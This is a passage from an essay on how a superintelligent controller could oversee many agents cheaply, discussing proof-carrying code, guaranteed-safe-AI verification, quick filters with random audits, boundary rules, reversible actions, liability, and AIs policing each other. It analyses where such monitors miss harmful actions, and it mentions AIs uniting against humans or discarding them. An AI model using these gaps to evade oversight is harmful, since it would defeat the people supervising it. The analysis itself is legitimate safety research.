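Another way to divide the work is to have agents rely on one another's promises. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) applies this idea, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, to shields. A designer shows that each agent is safe as long as the others keep certain promises, and that each agent keeps its own. Quotas work the same way, since Dora can safely draw 10 units only if the others stay within their quotas. The paper's learning method suits systems whose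 dependencies don't form a circle, such as a line of cars where each driver only has to react to the car in front. The programs in the imaginary stock market all react to a price they all affect, so their dependencies form a circle.

### Knowledge that no single mind has

An older argument, which the economist Friedrich Hayek directed at economic planning, holds that no central authority can know enough to decide well for a whole society. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the facts a planner's calculations start from are never available to a single mind. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Dora knows that her crops will die without water today, and Emil knows that he could just as well wash his truck tomorrow, but neither fact is in the ledger.

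Hayek was writing about human planners with paper records. Much of what they lacked was ordinary information about particular places and times. A superintelligence with sensors everywhere could collect a lot of this information, such as the moisture in every field, and would have no trouble processing it, though news from distant places would arrive late.

Some knowledge would be harder to collect because it doesn't exist until somebody has to make a choice. Dora may not know how much her crops are worth to her until she learns what she would have to give up for them. A controller could try to predict her choice, but it would have to know her about as well as she knows herself. Other agents would also hide what they know from the controller.

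The Sysop has another problem if its inhabitants become very intelligent. A thousand minds, each a hundredth of its size, could together know ten times as much as the Sysop can store. It could still inspect any one of them closely, but it couldn't keep a full copy of what they all know, let alone work out what every group of them might do together.

For many tasks, though, a controller needs far less knowledge than a planner. To protect the reservoir, it has to know how much water people draw but not why they want it. It could sell the 100 units each day and let the price rise until demand falls to that amount. Emil would then put off washing his truck, and Dora would get her water if she could afford it, without either of them explaining why they wanted it. Hayek thought prices coordinate people in much the same way throughout an economy.

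The argument has more force when the controller has to compare the value of people's projects, as it would if it tried to get the most out of a risk budget. It also matters when the danger comes from a combination of actions that no rule forbids. If one person buys a chemical and another rents a room as part of a plan they made over dinner, the controller could not learn of the plan from orders and leases. To find out in time, it would probably have had to listen to their conversation.

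## Ways to judge fewer actions

A controller that had to follow every conversation and assess every combination of plans would have an enormous amount to do. Several methods would let it skip the full judgement for most actions. They weaken different premises of the objection, but all of them reduce safety or freedom to some extent.

### Making the agent find the proof

Finding an answer often takes much more work than checking one. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to get to 83, but checking that the factors are 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication.

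A controller can use this difference by asking agents to prove that their programs are safe. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how to do this for people who want to run untrusted programs at full speed.

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory set aside for it.
2. The author writes a program and attaches a formal proof that it follows the policy.
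3. The owner's computer goes through the program and derives a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program follows the policy.
4. A small checking program tests whether the proof establishes this statement. If it does, the owner can run the program without monitoring it.

The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the third step will usually produce a different statement, and the proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is safe too.

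Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on packet filters, small programs that sort a computer's network traffic. Checking a filter's proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran without any safety checks. A controller that works this way judges each program once, even if the program then acts millions of times.

Requiring agents to submit a proof with each plan weakens the premise that working out the consequences takes too long, because the agent does most of that work before it asks for permission. The controller can also refuse any plan whose proof takes too long to check, so hostile agents can't swamp it with complicated plans.

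The controller will also refuse some safe programs because their authors can't find a proof. The hardness result for the do-no-harm standard suggests that some innocent plans have no short proof. Honest agents could choose plans that are easy to prove safe, but writing the proof may still take much longer than writing the program. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports about 20 person-years of work on the proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Agents could therefore spend years preparing their requests, even though the controller would grant permission quickly.

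### Guarantees about the outside world

A rule about memory concerns only the inside of a computer. To prove that a robot won't hurt anybody, its designers also need a mathematical description of people, stairs and hot water. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for such guarantees. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

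The best evidence would be a proof that the system always meets the specification. If nobody can find one, the verifier might provide an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Society could then set a numerical standard, such as a maximum number of accidents of a given size per year.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this much assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that rate may change if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding later brought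 the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The models a controller needs may be much harder to build than the good models engineers have of bridges. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objected that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of living bodies and societies detailed enough to prove much about them. Gu and Zhu's controller for software releases came with a proof, but its model had only 32 states.

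Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. This caution protects against some mistakes in the model but makes the controller more restrictive. If the model allows that any new molecule might be poisonous, the verifier can't clear any new medicine. The specification is also hard to write, because it may need formal definitions of harm and causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed some definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once in case one is wrong.

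The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has since backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme looked for early uses in areas such as energy networks, which seems sensible because engineers understand how power grids behave. A world model broad enough for the Sysop is a much more distant goal.

### A quick look before a long one

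A controller can also take a quick look at every action and fully examine only the doubtful ones. Yudkowsky's quick test for large, irreversible damage was a version of this. If the quick look takes c₁ units of work, the full examination takes c₂, and a fraction *p* of actions need the full examination, the average work per action is c₁ + *p*·c₂. The table assumes c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1,000.

| Share of actions examined in full | Mean cost per action |
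|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5.5% (as with Anthropic's classifiers) | 56 |
| 50% | 501 |
| All, without a quick look | 1,000 |

The objection's second premise may therefore be true of one action in a thousand and still hardly matter to the controller's total workload.

But the full examination can't catch a harmful action that the quick look has let through. If the quick look catches 99% of harmful actions, even a perfect second stage can't raise the total above 99%. To meet the earlier risk budget, the quick look would have to miss no more than about one harmful action in 37 million. It can make many more mistakes about harmless actions, since those mistakes only lead to unnecessary examinations. Designers can make it refer anything remotely suspicious, but if it refers too many actions, most of the saving disappears.

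The controller could look for gaps in its filter by fully examining a random sample of the actions that pass. Suppose agents take a billion actions a day, and the filter misses ten of the thousand that are harmful. Examining one in ten thousand of the passed actions adds only about 0.1 units to the mean cost. But the sample would include a missed action only about once every 1,000 days, so a serious gap could go undetected for years.

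The delay would also fall mostly on a few people. Someone who cooks and gardens all day might never need a full examination, while a virologist might need one for nearly everything she does. If each examination takes a month, her research could almost stop even though the average delay across society is tiny.

### Guarding boundaries

The controller can also check whether an action crosses a boundary, without forecasting its consequences. Everyone controls their own body and a certain amount of matter, and nobody may interfere with these without the owner's consent. If Hugo wants to knock down a wall, the controller checks who owns it and whether the owner has agreed. It doesn't have to consider what Hugo will do with the bricks. The Sysop's rules of citizenship mostly work this way.

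This defines harm mostly without mentioning consequences, so it avoids the premise that friendliness depends on them. Deciding where the boundaries are still takes some forecasting, however. Friedman (1989), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, imagined firing an extremely powerful laser at a neighbour's front door, which clearly violates the neighbour's rights, and then reducing the beam to the brightness of a torch. The two cases differ only in degree, but a ban on all light that reaches other people's property would stop anyone from switching on a lamp at home. Somebody therefore has to find out how light, noise and smoke affect people, and set limits for each. But the controller needs this research only once for each limit, and can then apply the limit to billions of actions.

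Risks are harder to deal with. If Hugo builds a badly designed reactor in his garden, it crosses no boundary until it leaks or explodes. To stop him in time, the controller has to estimate how likely a leak or explosion is.

Some harms don't cross any boundary. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI much smarter than humans could respect their property rights and still harm them, by manipulating them into bad decisions or selling them addictive substances. It could also trick them into a series of trades that leaves them with almost nothing. If Greta agrees to 500 trades and loses 1% of her remaining assets each time, she keeps less than 1% of what she had.

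The controller could accept consent only if it was informed and free of manipulation. It would then have to judge what Greta understood, what the other party knew, and whether she would have agreed without the pressure. When people deal with much more intelligent agents, these judgments would bring back a lot of the work that the boundaries were supposed to save.

### Acting first and undoing later

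A database can let transactions go ahead without waiting for locks and check for conflicts afterwards. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) describes a method in which each transaction works on private copies of the records. When a transaction finishes, the system checks whether it conflicts with others. The system makes the changes permanent if there is no conflict, and otherwise discards them and restarts the transaction.

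A controller could also let an action take effect and examine it while there is still time to reverse it. For example, a bank could make a payment available immediately but keep the right to take it back for a day. This weakens the objection's third premise, because the agent can continue before the controller's decision is final.

Suppose judging an action takes one second and undoing one wastes an hour. If the controller judges each action before it happens, agents lose a second every time. They lose less time on average if it judges afterwards and undoes fewer than one action in 3,600. If it undoes one in a million, the average loss is 0.0036 seconds per action.

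Undoing an action becomes harder as others build on it. Suppose each action leads to two more an hour later. To reverse the first action and everything that followed from it after ten hours, the controller would have to undo 2,046 other actions. Most of the agents who took those actions would have done nothing wrong, and some might have refused to rely on the first action if they had known it was provisional. The controller therefore still has a reason to judge actions quickly.

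Before allowing an action provisionally, the controller also has to judge whether it could undo that action. Deleting a shared file doesn't undo the sharing if somebody has already copied it. Few physical actions are exactly reversible, so the controller needs a standard for which differences matter. A burnt forest may grow back in a century, but the animals that died in the fire won't return. It is often easier to judge whether an action is reversible than to judge everything it might lead to, but an agent planning a catastrophe would try hard to make its last step look reversible.

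### Punishing harm afterwards

Human societies prevent many crimes by threatening to punish them. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed offenders as people who compare what they might gain with what they might lose. In the simplest case, offenders care only about the average result, and a penalty deters a crime if its size times the probability of punishment exceeds the gain. If a theft brings in €1,000 and the police catch one thief in ten, the fine has to be more than €10,000.

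This greatly reduces the controller's work. In a society with a billion actions a day, a thousand of them harmful, the controller would have to judge only those thousand, and nobody would wait for permission. Agents would do the forecasting themselves, and they know their own plans better than the controller does. A superintelligence might also catch nearly every offender, and then a fine slightly above €1,000 would deter the thief. But it would probably have to watch people closely to do so, which can have chilling effects.

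The method fails for some kinds of harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating their behaviour in advance. Liability works better when people understand their own risks better than a regulator does, and it takes less administrative work because most risky acts never lead to a case. Regulation works better when offenders can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, for instance because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace its cause.

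Suppose a laboratory has assets of €20 million and runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do €1 billion of damage. The average damage is €10 million, so society would gain from a €1 million safety system that removes the risk. But the laboratory can lose at most €20 million, so its own average loss is only €200,000 and it has no financial reason to buy the system.

In the extreme case of extinction, nobody would be left to enforce a penalty. Penalties also have little effect on a terrorist who expects to die or an agent that believes its experiment is safe.

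*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed making AI companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If there were a thousand such accidents for every catastrophe, a company might pay a thousandth of the catastrophe's damage for each one. This would give companies a reason to be careful before a catastrophe happens, and courts would have to estimate what might have happened in only a few cases. But if the law valued a life at €1 million, a thousandth of the damage from losing eight billion lives would be €8 trillion, which is too much for a company to pay. So punishment can save the controller a lot of work on ordinary crimes, but it can't replace prevention where one mistake could cause human extinction.

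### Law among unequal agents

If agents never wanted to do harm, a controller would have much less to do. Laws and markets can have some of the same effect by making it in agents' interest to behave well. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, considered this approach in "Friendly Superintelligence", a talk at the Extro5 conference in 2001. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought that relying only on legal and economic controls would be problematic, but that adding them to other approaches would make a strategy more robust.

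The economist Robin Hanson puts much more trust in law. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his view, older and younger generations have often had conflicting values, and the conflict between humans and AIs would be similar. He would handle it through a legal system that both sides have an interest in keeping. If AIs respect people's property and get what they want through voluntary exchange, people need not care very much what the AIs want. Humanity might then live on a small fraction of the world's wealth and let the AIs have the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this to retirement, since younger people could join together and take pensioners' savings, but don't.

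A controller would have few actions to judge if agents obeyed the law, but Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that self-interest would keep powerful AIs law-abiding. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of Britain's working horses, which fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 as engines replaced them. All the horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Human workers could also become worth less than their upkeep. AIs might then gain more by getting rid of people and using their resources for something else than by trading with them.

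Sotala and Yampolskiy also expect that some AIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever society they join. They conclude that these proposals need strong enforcement, which humans and narrow AIs could not provide against very powerful AIs. The enforcers would have to be powerful AIs with the right values, so somebody would first have to work out how to build a trustworthy AI. Such enforcers would be close to a controller, though enforcing a known legal code takes less foresight than preventing every possible catastrophe.

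### Agents that watch one another

The agents could also do the enforcing themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a proposal by Goertzel and a colleague for a community of AIs of roughly equal intelligence that police one another, so that if one starts to go wrong, the others can stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, compare such a network to the immune system, which helps stop any of the body's 30 trillion cells from multiplying without limit. (The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since cancer kills nearly ten million people a year.)

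When agents police each other, adding agents is less likely to overload the controller, because it also adds judges. If every agent spends a fixed share of its computation on watching its neighbours, society as a whole spends that same share, however many agents there are. Neighbours can also respond faster than a distant controller because they are closer.

Turchin and Denkenberger think such a network can last only if the AIs all benefit from cooperation and can settle conflicts peacefully. The AIs should also have different goals, so that a mistake in one AI's goals doesn't determine everyone's future, though some of the goals may then be bad for humans. They acknowledge that a single AI might kill everyone by acting locally, for instance by building a huge cobalt bomb or a dangerous virus, but they think many AIs could probably watch one another closely enough to prevent this or contain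 the damage. To do that, each AI would have to look inside its neighbours' laboratories and computers, much as the Sysop would. If defences were strong enough to keep neighbours out, the network couldn't stop a hell polis.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add that having AIs police one another protects against a fault in one AI but not against a fault that most of them share. Shared faults are quite likely because developers often reuse earlier designs. The AIs might also unite against humans instead of stopping one another. The network's safety depends on most of its members being friendly, and if a controller could rely on that, its job would already be easier.

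### A superintelligence that withdraws

Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules instead of staying to judge everybody. It would then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it any more. But he regarded this picture as only a human guess and thought programmers should not build it into the AI. He thought they should instead have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

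A reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, apparently Robin Hanson, objected in a comment on the post that this procedure would still express the builders' own preference, and that many people would therefore see the attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that somebody who chooses to divide a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as somebody who seizes all of it. That is a good defence of the builders' motives, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in whether the builders should have that power.

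A superintelligence could control people much faster by making some harmful actions impossible, so that it wouldn't have to judge each attempt. Nobody has to decide whether a particular spaceship may travel faster than light, because the laws of nature prevent it. A superintelligence could similarly replace the world's DNA printers with ones that can't produce smallpox. The new printers would work without delay for everything else, and nobody would have to investigate the customers.

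All the judging would then happen in advance, so the rules would have to cover dangers that nobody has met yet. A printer that can't produce any known pathogen might still produce a new one, and a superintelligence that has vanished can't correct the mistake. If it stays in case something goes wrong, it has to keep watching, and it keeps its power to stop everyone. On Pettit's account, people would escape that power only if the superintelligence disappeared, and even then they might have no way to change the rules it left behind.
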